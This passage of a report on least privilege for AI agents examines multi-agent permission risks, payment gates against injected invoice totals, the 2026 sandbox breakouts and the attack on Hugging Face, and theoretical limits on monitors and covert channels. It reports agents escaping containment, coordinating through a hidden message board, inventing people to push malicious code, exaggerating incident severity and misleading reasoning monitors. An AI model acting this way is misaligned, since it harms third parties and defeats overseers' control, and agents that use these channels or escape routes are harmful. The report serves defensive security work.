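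Disclosures that are each permitted can also combine to exceed what the user consented to. In a live test of this problem, an agent running on an open-weight model broke the overall policy in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked disclosures cumulatively eliminated the violations. In a separate offline audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure tested, but this was the model's own behaviour, which no guard enforced.

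Combinations are harder to find when the permissions belong to different agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes reviewing what an agent can do through other agents as well as what it can do directly. The method draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation. A simplified version of one of Parisel's examples has two agents:

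| Agent | Can write | Can read |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | A market-risk report, and evidence for a review | The decision, and the release it requested |
| Decider | The decision | The evidence, and the deployment policy |

The requester can't approve its own request, and the decider can't open the release. But the requester writes the evidence the decider relies on, so anyone who takes over the requester may be able to get the approval. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. The method also flags the reverse case, in which an approving agent can influence the agent that receives access. It also flags any influence between parts of the organisation that policy keeps separate.

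To measure how far apart two permissions are, the method uses this formula:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The market-risk report belongs to Finance and the deployment policy to Engineering. Both departments are in Operations, one level below the top, so D = 1. With F = 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.219. Parisel sets the threshold for an arrow at exactly this value, so the link from requester to decider counts. Each agent stays below a separate limit of 0.5 on the spread of its own permissions, so a review of individual agents would approve both.

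The choice of threshold strongly affects which links the method flags. Two equally sensitive resources in different parts of Finance have a distance of only 0.055, so with these settings the method would ignore an invoice agent that could mislead a payment agent in the same department. A lower threshold would include that link, along with many harmless ones. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms it raises. The method also treats reading a file and deleting it as equally far from any other action, and ignores the order in which actions happen. For now it seems most useful for deciding which connections a person should review.

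Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested whether agents would use their access to interfere with each other when no attacker was involved. Agents worked in pairs, each with its own task and the technical ability to interfere with the other's. In one experiment, agents interfered only if interference was on their list of options. When it was listed with its payoff and the agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did so in 100 runs of a similar test.

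In another experiment, the agents handled security incidents and needed the same limited resource, which went to the more severe incident. Kanchi added checks that restricted each agent to its own incident. These blocked all direct interference and reduced the other agent's avoidable missed deadlines from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to at most one. But an agent could still exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get priority, and neither defence tested could detect this. Reporting severity was part of the agent's job, so removing that permission would have stopped legitimate reports too.

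### A wrong total sent to the right address

The invoice assistant has the same problem, since white text in an invoice can make it report 90,000 instead of 9,000 even under a perfect policy. Information-flow rules can keep an invoice's contents from determining the recipient, but they can't keep them from affecting the total, because a correct total also depends on those contents.

Preventing this harm requires a check on the content of the agent's actions. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a gate made of ordinary code between an agent and a payment system. In its example, the gate rejects any invoice above $50,000, requires a person to approve any above $10,000 and accepts only registered suppliers. The gate checks only whether the proposed payment is acceptable, so it does not need to detect the malicious instruction.

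If the accounts department used such a gate, it would reject the payment of 90,000 but let through a false total of 9,900. An attacker who added 900 to a weekly payment could take 46,800 in a year without any payment reaching the level that needs approval. A limit on each supplier's yearly total would reduce that loss, but legitimate bills vary, so the limit would have to be set somewhat above the expected total.

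A better check compares the amounts with an independent record. The model could extract the amount from each invoice. Ordinary code could then compare it with the purchase order, add up the amounts that match, and set the others aside for a person. O'Reilly recommends checking a proposed payment against the company's own records instead of the figure in an email. This works only if the records come from a different source than the amounts being checked. If another agent filled in the purchase orders by reading the same invoices, the two figures could agree and both be wrong.

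The total also has to reach the check as a separate field. If the assistant writes a free-form email, a program must first work out which number is the total, and using a language model for that would give the attacker another chance to mislead a model. The assistant could instead pass the total to a tool that checks it and inserts it into a fixed message.

Some decisions have no record to check against, such as whether a supplier's complaint deserves a refund. For these, O'Reilly suggests making actions reversible and having a person review the expensive ones. The accounts department could hold each payment for two days and send the manager who ordered the goods a notice with the amount and the original invoice. The delay helps only if the manager reads the notice in time to cancel the payment. It works less well for secrets, because a company can't recall a customer list that someone has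 already copied.

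## What did the agent breakouts of 2026 show about sandboxes?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. To measure the most a model could do, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block such work, so the test environment was the main protection for everyone else. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment. Anthropic's agents had an open internet connection by mistake, while AISI's agents were deliberately given one.

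### How OpenAI meant to isolate its agents

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each test run had its own container, where the agent could use a shell, run Python and install packages. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately.

Packages normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI didn't want containers to contact those registries directly, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and passed it on. Many containers had no other route to the outside.

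The breakout happened during ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

### What the shared package store allowed

OpenAI intended Artifactory to supply packages, but agents could also write files there. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the store as a message board. OpenAI had given them a login with write access, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. In the first section's terms, the needed set was permission to read packages, but the granted set also included permission to write.

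METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the AI evaluator's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that agents used such a board to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

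Many runs also used the same login to fetch packages. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that Artifactory could not tell these runs apart, however well their containers separated them. On 26 June, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights through the shared login. They then created permanent accounts and ran their own code inside Artifactory. Separate logins would not have removed the flaw, but they would have made it easier to trace the activity to one run and cut that run off.

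OpenAI also assumed that blocking direct connections to the internet would keep the agents offline. On 9 July, an agent gained root on the virtual machine (VM) around its container and tried to connect from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then exploited weaknesses in Artifactory to make it send the request instead. Artifactory needed internet access, so it became a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A container is offline only if it can't connect to the internet directly or through any service it can reach.

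### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI gave them a larger reasoning budget.

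This suggests that agents test a sandbox most when they have no legitimate way to finish their task, and they may spend the rest of their budget doing so. Training had made this worse. OpenAI found that the research model's attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common over one of its training runs, and that these attempts had sometimes earned it a reward.

The agents wanted the answers to the test. Once online, they inferred that Hugging Face might host them.

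### How a dataset opened Hugging Face's servers

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The accounts had permission to upload.

Hugging Face's dataset workers are servers that open uploaded datasets, for example to display the first few rows. For this, a worker needs to read the uploaded file and return part of its contents. The loader on these workers could do much more. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) identifies two weaknesses that the agents exploited, according to the summary quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*:

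- The HDF5 format lets a dataset keep its numbers in a separate file. An agent uploaded a dataset that named files on the worker itself, and the worker returned their contents as if they were data. This gave the agent the worker's secret keys and its source code.
- The loader filled in a Jinja template from the dataset's configuration without restricting what the template could do, so the template could run code on the worker.

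Both are failures of safe loading, because a stranger's file made the loader do more than read it. The first part of the attack would not work on a safetensors file, whose header can refer only to positions inside the same file. Transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment that is meant to stop attacks like the second part. Hugging Face had developed both protections for models, but neither covered these datasets.

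The HDF5 weakness also shows that a safe loader has to limit what it reads as well as what it runs. Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described both weaknesses as ways to run code. According to the later timeline and OpenAI's report, the HDF5 file only disclosed other files, but that was enough to expose credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents eventually ran code on 41 production workers, and what they could do next depended on the credentials they found there. Least privilege worked against one GPT-5.6 agent. The agent obtained a worker's temporary credentials and could read details of that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent used a worker's credentials to read a secret for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers). With that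 secret, it could list about 54 destinations. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters.

The agents downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the tests. The compromised workers received commands through a public dataset on Hugging Face and uploaded their results there. As with the ARTEX malware, an allowlist that included Hugging Face would not have stopped this traffic.

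If each dataset had been opened in a disposable sandbox with no credentials and no network, the same two weaknesses would have given the agents very little. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes that allowed code to run, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

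| Date (2026) | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not stop the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and responders found an unauthorised account | Rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the known flaws |
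| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | Asked the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Stopped the tests, and linked them to Hugging Face a day later |

The rebuilt Artifactory went online early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were back on the internet. They also built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but left the agents with a shared service that could reach the internet.

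The cleanup after the July attacks was incomplete too. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material for making administrator credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone in the environment could read. Earlier agents had left it there. The new agents used it to regain administrator access, then took control of a research cluster.

OpenAI says the message board's significance was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team that saw the board in May did nothing about it, and that OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July without fixing a flaw in its Linux kernel that had been public for weeks.

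### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. This was probably the most useful change, because the message board and the main route to the internet both depended on Artifactory. High-risk runs may now use only a cached internet service that OpenAI provides for specific workflows.

OpenAI also requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in VMs. A VM is harder to escape than the container that agents broke out of on 19 July using a publicly known kernel flaw. It would not have prevented the message board, which required only ordinary access to Artifactory, or the requests agents sent through Artifactory by exploiting flaws in it.

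The new design has two independent layers of network control, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster. Two layers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If each had a 1% chance of failing, both would fail only one time in 10,000. But if both make an exception for the same package store, a single flaw in that store can let an agent through both.

OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and staff who receive an alert must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It says the current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, running the models with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the July tests are weak evidence of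 how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts confirmed a fourth, which Anthropic had found in August, and turned up nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

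In each case, the agent's task was to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The prompt said the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The agents did not have to get past a network restriction, so these cases are not evidence that a working one would fail.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It did this in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of production data.
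- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

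In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. It thought the agents had believed they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

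Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. But it also describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers, and its results partly support this. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training reduces the risk, but 30% is still far too high to do without the network limit.

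A new monitor that reads the models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. OpenAI's confidence in a similar method may therefore not be justified for models that rationalise their actions.

### The UK institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action on the real internet. These were nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

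In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, and none tried to. But the VMs the agents ran in protected only AISI's own systems, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools. A short list of permitted download sites, with uploads blocked, could have met that need. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls.

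| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Flaws in a shared service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 7 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Cooperation between agents | Extensive | None | Some |
| Who first noticed the attack | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI, while tests were running |

### Is a better sandbox enough?

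Horatau, a security engineer, considers the OpenAI incident an ordinary containment failure. OpenAI put agents trained to find flaws in an environment where they could all reach one service with internet access. Security engineers have dealt with similar problems for over 30 years, and modern web browsers are built on the assumption that attackers will eventually break their sandboxes. On this view, much of what looked like a new ability in the models also came from a badly designed environment.

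The record supports much of this. The message board required no exploit, no one acted on an alert in June, and the first cleanup left the agents with the same kind of route to the internet. Some of the narrow limits that OpenAI and Hugging Face had set did hold, such as the network control that blocked an agent that had root access.

Others think capable agents make any single boundary unreliable. Willison (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the best models "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says an ordinary VM won't work either, and quotes a tester who saw GPT-5.6-Cyber repeatedly succeed against one. The tester blames the amount of software an agent can attack, which even a harmless feature such as a display increases.

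Agents also have the advantage of numbers and speed. If each agent had a 0.1% chance of finding a usable flaw, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 independent agents would find it, and the rest could then learn of it through a message board. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July alone, or more than five a minute. Hugging Face concluded that this speed makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

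The two sides partly agree. Horatau also wants several layers of defence, and OpenAI says that least privilege and isolation remain as vital as ever but that no single control is fully robust. They disagree about whether a well-built conventional sandbox would have held. The OpenAI incident can't settle this, because its sandbox had an obvious hole. The VM test is better evidence that standard isolation can fail against the strongest models, though it used an off-the-shelf VM rather than one stripped down for the purpose.

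Relying on the model's own judgment instead would be risky. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

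In a passage quoted by Willison, Green notes that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but still influenced each other through instructions they left in Artifactory, the package store. Stronger sandboxes around each agent would not solve this problem. Personal agents that read email, Slack messages and shared documents have similar channels, and an injected instruction could make each agent pass it on to the next, as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI could remove Artifactory, but an email assistant needs access to email.

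The limits on such agents have to cover what they do through permitted channels. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gives the example of a gym's booking agent that was allowed to call the right service but could change anyone's reservation. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition. Closing off unintended channels is also difficult. In late September, after the changes above had begun, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

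## Which limits follow from theory?

Better engineering could have closed the DNS route, but some limits on least privilege would remain even in software without bugs. Four papers published between 1953 and 2000 describe the best known of these limits. Three contain mathematical proofs, and the fourth, on hidden channels, relies on examples. The papers are about guarantees that hold in every case, so a method that can't work in general may still work on most of the programs people use.

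### No scanner can recognise every harmful program

No scanner can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would do harm, such as deleting the user's files. This follows from a theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) about the set of outputs that a program can produce. If some of these sets have a certain property and others don't, no general method can take any program and decide whether its set of outputs has that property. The same reasoning applies to actions such as deleting a file. It doesn't apply to the program's text, so a scanner can easily check whether a file contains the word "delete".

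The usual proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong. For any program P, someone can also write a new program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the user's files. The new program does harm if and only if P stops, so a perfect scanner for harm would also solve the halting problem.

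*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any test of reasonable length.

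It is easier to prove that a program is harmful than that it is harmless. If a program tries to delete files in a sandbox, that is proof that it is harmful. But a program that has behaved well for a thousand steps may still do harm on the next one.

A time limit makes the question answerable, but not quickly. If every program must stop after an hour, a checker can run each one in a sandbox for an hour. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take roughly the whole hour on some programs, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. In the worst case, inspecting code in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action. Limiting memory doesn't help much either, since a program with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 possible states, and stepping through them at a billion per second would take about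 40 trillion years.

These limits don't prevent a developer from proving that one particular program is harmless. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular cases. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the hard cases are rare unless someone builds them on purpose. That finding is less reassuring when scanning model files, because attackers do build files on purpose.

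### Why allowlists escape the problem

An allowlist avoids Rice's theorem by checking something simpler than what a file will do. PyTorch's weights-only loader, for example, checks only whether a pickle's functions are on its list. If no combination of the permitted functions can do harm, every file the loader accepts is harmless. It also rejects some harmless files, as the tests on Hugging Face models showed.

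When files can contain any program, a checker that approves only safe programs cannot approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle proves that every such checker misses infinitely many safe programs and shows how to construct one. This program searches for a proof that the checker approves it and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. Such a checker can never approve it, so the program never takes the forbidden action and is therefore safe. It is only slightly longer than the checker.

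Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. It doesn't have to classify everything else correctly. Safetensors does this for model weights, which can be stored as numbers and a short header. The format contains no instructions, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. Coding agents are harder to restrict this way because they have to run new code that nobody has reviewed. Sandboxes limit what that code can reach, whatever it does.

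### Can a permission reach the wrong person?

Permissions can spread after someone grants them. A file's owner may share it, and an agent may pass its access to a sub-agent. Before granting a permission, an administrator would like to know whether it could ever reach someone who shouldn't have it. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no general method can determine this.

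Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file or another subject). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. A system also has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

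The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It represents each square of the tape as a subject, and the symbol on that square as a right the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Ownership links each square to the next, and commands carry out the machine's moves, adding a subject whenever the machine needs more tape. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

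People may still be able to prove a particular system safe despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues compare the problem to ambiguity in programming-language grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can still prove that their own grammar isn't.

Restricting the commands can also make the question decidable. The table below combines their results with those in Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* and O'Reilly's security textbook chapter *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.

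| Type of system | Can an algorithm always decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Commands that only add things | No |
| One operation per command | Yes |
| No new subjects or objects | Yes, but it may take impractically long |
| A specific system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

Allowing only one operation per command is too strict for most real systems, because a user could not create a file and become its owner in the same step. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and corrected an error in the original proof for this case.

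The subset rule for delegation described earlier, which *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also recommends, limits the permissions a sub-agent can hold. If agents can gain permissions only through such delegation, a sub-agent can never hold one that the original agent lacked, however long the chain of delegation.

Approvals break this guarantee. In Parisel's example, the deciding agent could not open the release itself but could let another agent do so. When Harrison and colleagues test for leaks, they first remove any trusted subjects who could give the right away but won't. An approving agent that a malicious document could mislead should not be trusted in this way, so anyone running the test should assume that the agent will grant every right it can.

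### Signals through a busy disk

Information can escape even when no permission does. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to its owner. He described three kinds of channel that could carry it:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later. The notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package store worked this way.
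- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for using the program, whose last few digits could encode part of a secret.
- Covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the computer.

Suppose a confined program has a 256-bit key and shares a disk with a program that the attacker controls. Each second, the confined program either keeps the disk busy to signal a 1 or leaves it alone to signal a 0. The attacker's program detects the difference by timing its own disk reads. The whole key leaks in a little over four minutes, without either program opening a forbidden file or network connection.

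Other programs also use the disk, so the attacker will misread some bits. If one in ten is wrong, the confined program can send each bit nine times and the attacker can take the majority value. This takes 38 minutes and delivers the entire key without an error about 80% of the time. Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding can get the message through as long as the program has any effect on the system, however small.

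Lampson did not prove a theorem about this, and he doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but he considered this impractical because the ban would have to cover even routine requests to the operating system, which can also leak information. Alternatively, the customer could decide in advance what goes into each channel, for example by making the program use the disk at a fixed rate whatever it is doing. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels makes the system unreasonably slow.

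Lampson's cheaper alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The table shows how long different secrets would take to escape.

| Secret | At one bit per second | At one bit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 second | 1 hour |
| A 256-bit key | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 10.7 days |
| A 1 GB customer database | About 250 years | About 900,000 years |

Limiting a channel's speed protects large files well, and it can protect keys that are replaced often. At one bit per hour, a 256-bit key that is replaced every day loses at most 24 bits, and the attacker still has to guess the other 232. But the limit can't protect a very short secret, such as whether a company is about to be sold. It also has to apply to the combined output of every program with access to the secret, since ten programs with separate channels can leak ten times as fast.

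Agents can send data through faster channels than a busy disk. In the earlier example of Claude's web tool, each choice among 26 links could carry about 4.7 bits, so 55 choices would be enough to send a 256-bit key.

### What a monitor can enforce

Many of the defences described earlier are monitors, which watch a program's steps and block any that would break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only one run and can't predict what the program will do next. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

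- It judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if so, stop the program when it next tries to send a message. A monitor could similarly block the lethal trifecta by cutting off outside communication once an agent has read both private data and untrusted content.

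A rule that every request must eventually get an answer fails the third condition, because a program that has been silent for an hour may still answer in the next minute. Stopping the program would not produce an answer. A monitor that can prevent the invoice assistant from emailing a stranger still can't make it email the accounts department.

The rule that no secret may influence any output fails the first condition. For example, two programs might each read a secret digit, 0 or 1, after which one always prints 0 and the other prints the secret. If the secret is 0, a monitor observes the same steps from both. Allowing the output lets the second program leak, while blocking it stops the first program even though it leaks nothing. If the monitor allows 0 but blocks 1, the missing output reveals that the secret is 1. Whether a program leaks depends on what it would have printed with a different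 secret, and the monitor never observes that run.

Information-flow systems get around this by enforcing a stricter rule. As Schneider explains, the rule guarantees that secrets don't leak, but it also forbids some harmless behaviour. For example, a system might treat everything a program prints after reading a secret as secret. It would then stop both programs from printing to an outsider, even the one that always prints 0.

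This can be very restrictive for language models. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that nobody can yet track precisely which inputs affected which parts of a model's output. A system therefore has to assume that every input affected all of it. Soon almost everything carries every label, and the labels stop being useful. CaMeL and FIDES reduce the problem by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans the work.

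A tester who can run a program many times has more options than a monitor. The tester could try every possible secret and compare the outputs, but this takes two runs for a one-bit secret and 2^256 runs for a 256-bit key. Language models make the comparison harder because their outputs can vary at random even when the secret stays the same.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) extends Schneider's result to gates that check an agent's tool calls, whose effects are often irreversible. A gate that must not change acceptable behaviour can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute whether the calls so far are acceptable.

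Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. A rule about sending messages works only if it covers every way to send one, which for an agent includes opening a web page.

### When nobody knows in advance what a task needs

The theorems above assume that someone has already decided what to allow, which is often the hardest part with a general-purpose agent. An Android app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has only a request in ordinary language, which may change as the work goes on, with no fixed program and no developer to list permissions in advance.

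In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to comment. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions, which is secure but loses useful context. Or it could adjust the permissions while the agent's memory still contains text from strangers. The agent may also find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to read that too. This is helpful, but it looks much like a prompt injection, since in both cases the agent acts on text it has just read.

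The needed set, N, from the first section may be unknown when the task begins. Suppose an invoice may refer to a credit note in one of twelve monthly folders. A policy fixed at the start can open all twelve, at least eleven of which the agent won't need, or keep them closed and sometimes block legitimate work. A better model can't solve this, because the information is in an invoice the agent hasn't read yet. Once the agent has read the invoice, a stranger's text in it may have influenced any request the agent makes for more access.

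The problem is much smaller for narrow agents. An airline's booking agent performs a few kinds of action, and the airline already has written rules for them. The airline can fix the permitted kinds of action in advance and fill in the customer's identity from the login. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested such an agent with four checks on changes to bookings. Nearly all the improvement came from the check on whether a booking qualified for cancellation. The checks guarantee that a forbidden change won't go through, but not that the agent will then finish the task properly.

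*NOMOS* (2026) converted ten written airline rules into automatic checks and tested them. Without the checks, 359 of the agent's 413 changes (86.9%) broke a rule. With them, two of 28 did (7.1%), though with so few changes the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 23%. The number of changes that followed the rules also fell, from 54 to 26, so the checks may have prevented some legitimate work.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures how well a model can predict from a request which permissions the task needs. The dataset has 600 office tasks at an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan tested two models on 100 of the tasks: Claude Haiku 4.5, given a few examples, and RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model trained on the other 500.

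| Model | Tasks given a permission they did not need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |

Stricter settings reduced one kind of error and increased the other. No setting for either model met the standard Noyan had set in advance, that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a needed permission. Imperfect predictions still helped. Compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access, and adding RoBERTa's predictions raised this to 84.4%, including permissions removed by mistake.

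Independent experts agreed almost perfectly with Noyan's labels, so most of the errors came from the models and don't show that the needed set is always unclear. Newer models might make fewer errors. But each of these tasks came with one fixed description, so the test is weak evidence about needs that change halfway through. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its trained agent avoided excess permissions in all 1,020 runs on unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 689 for the untrained version, but the paper calls for harder and more ambiguous tests.

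One response is to plan for permissions to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege to include adjusting an agent's access as the task evolves. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it request more, up to a maximum its owner sets. Extra permissions expire and use up a limited budget. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, which lets it choose the least powerful one, but its developers would still have to give it a reason to save its budget.

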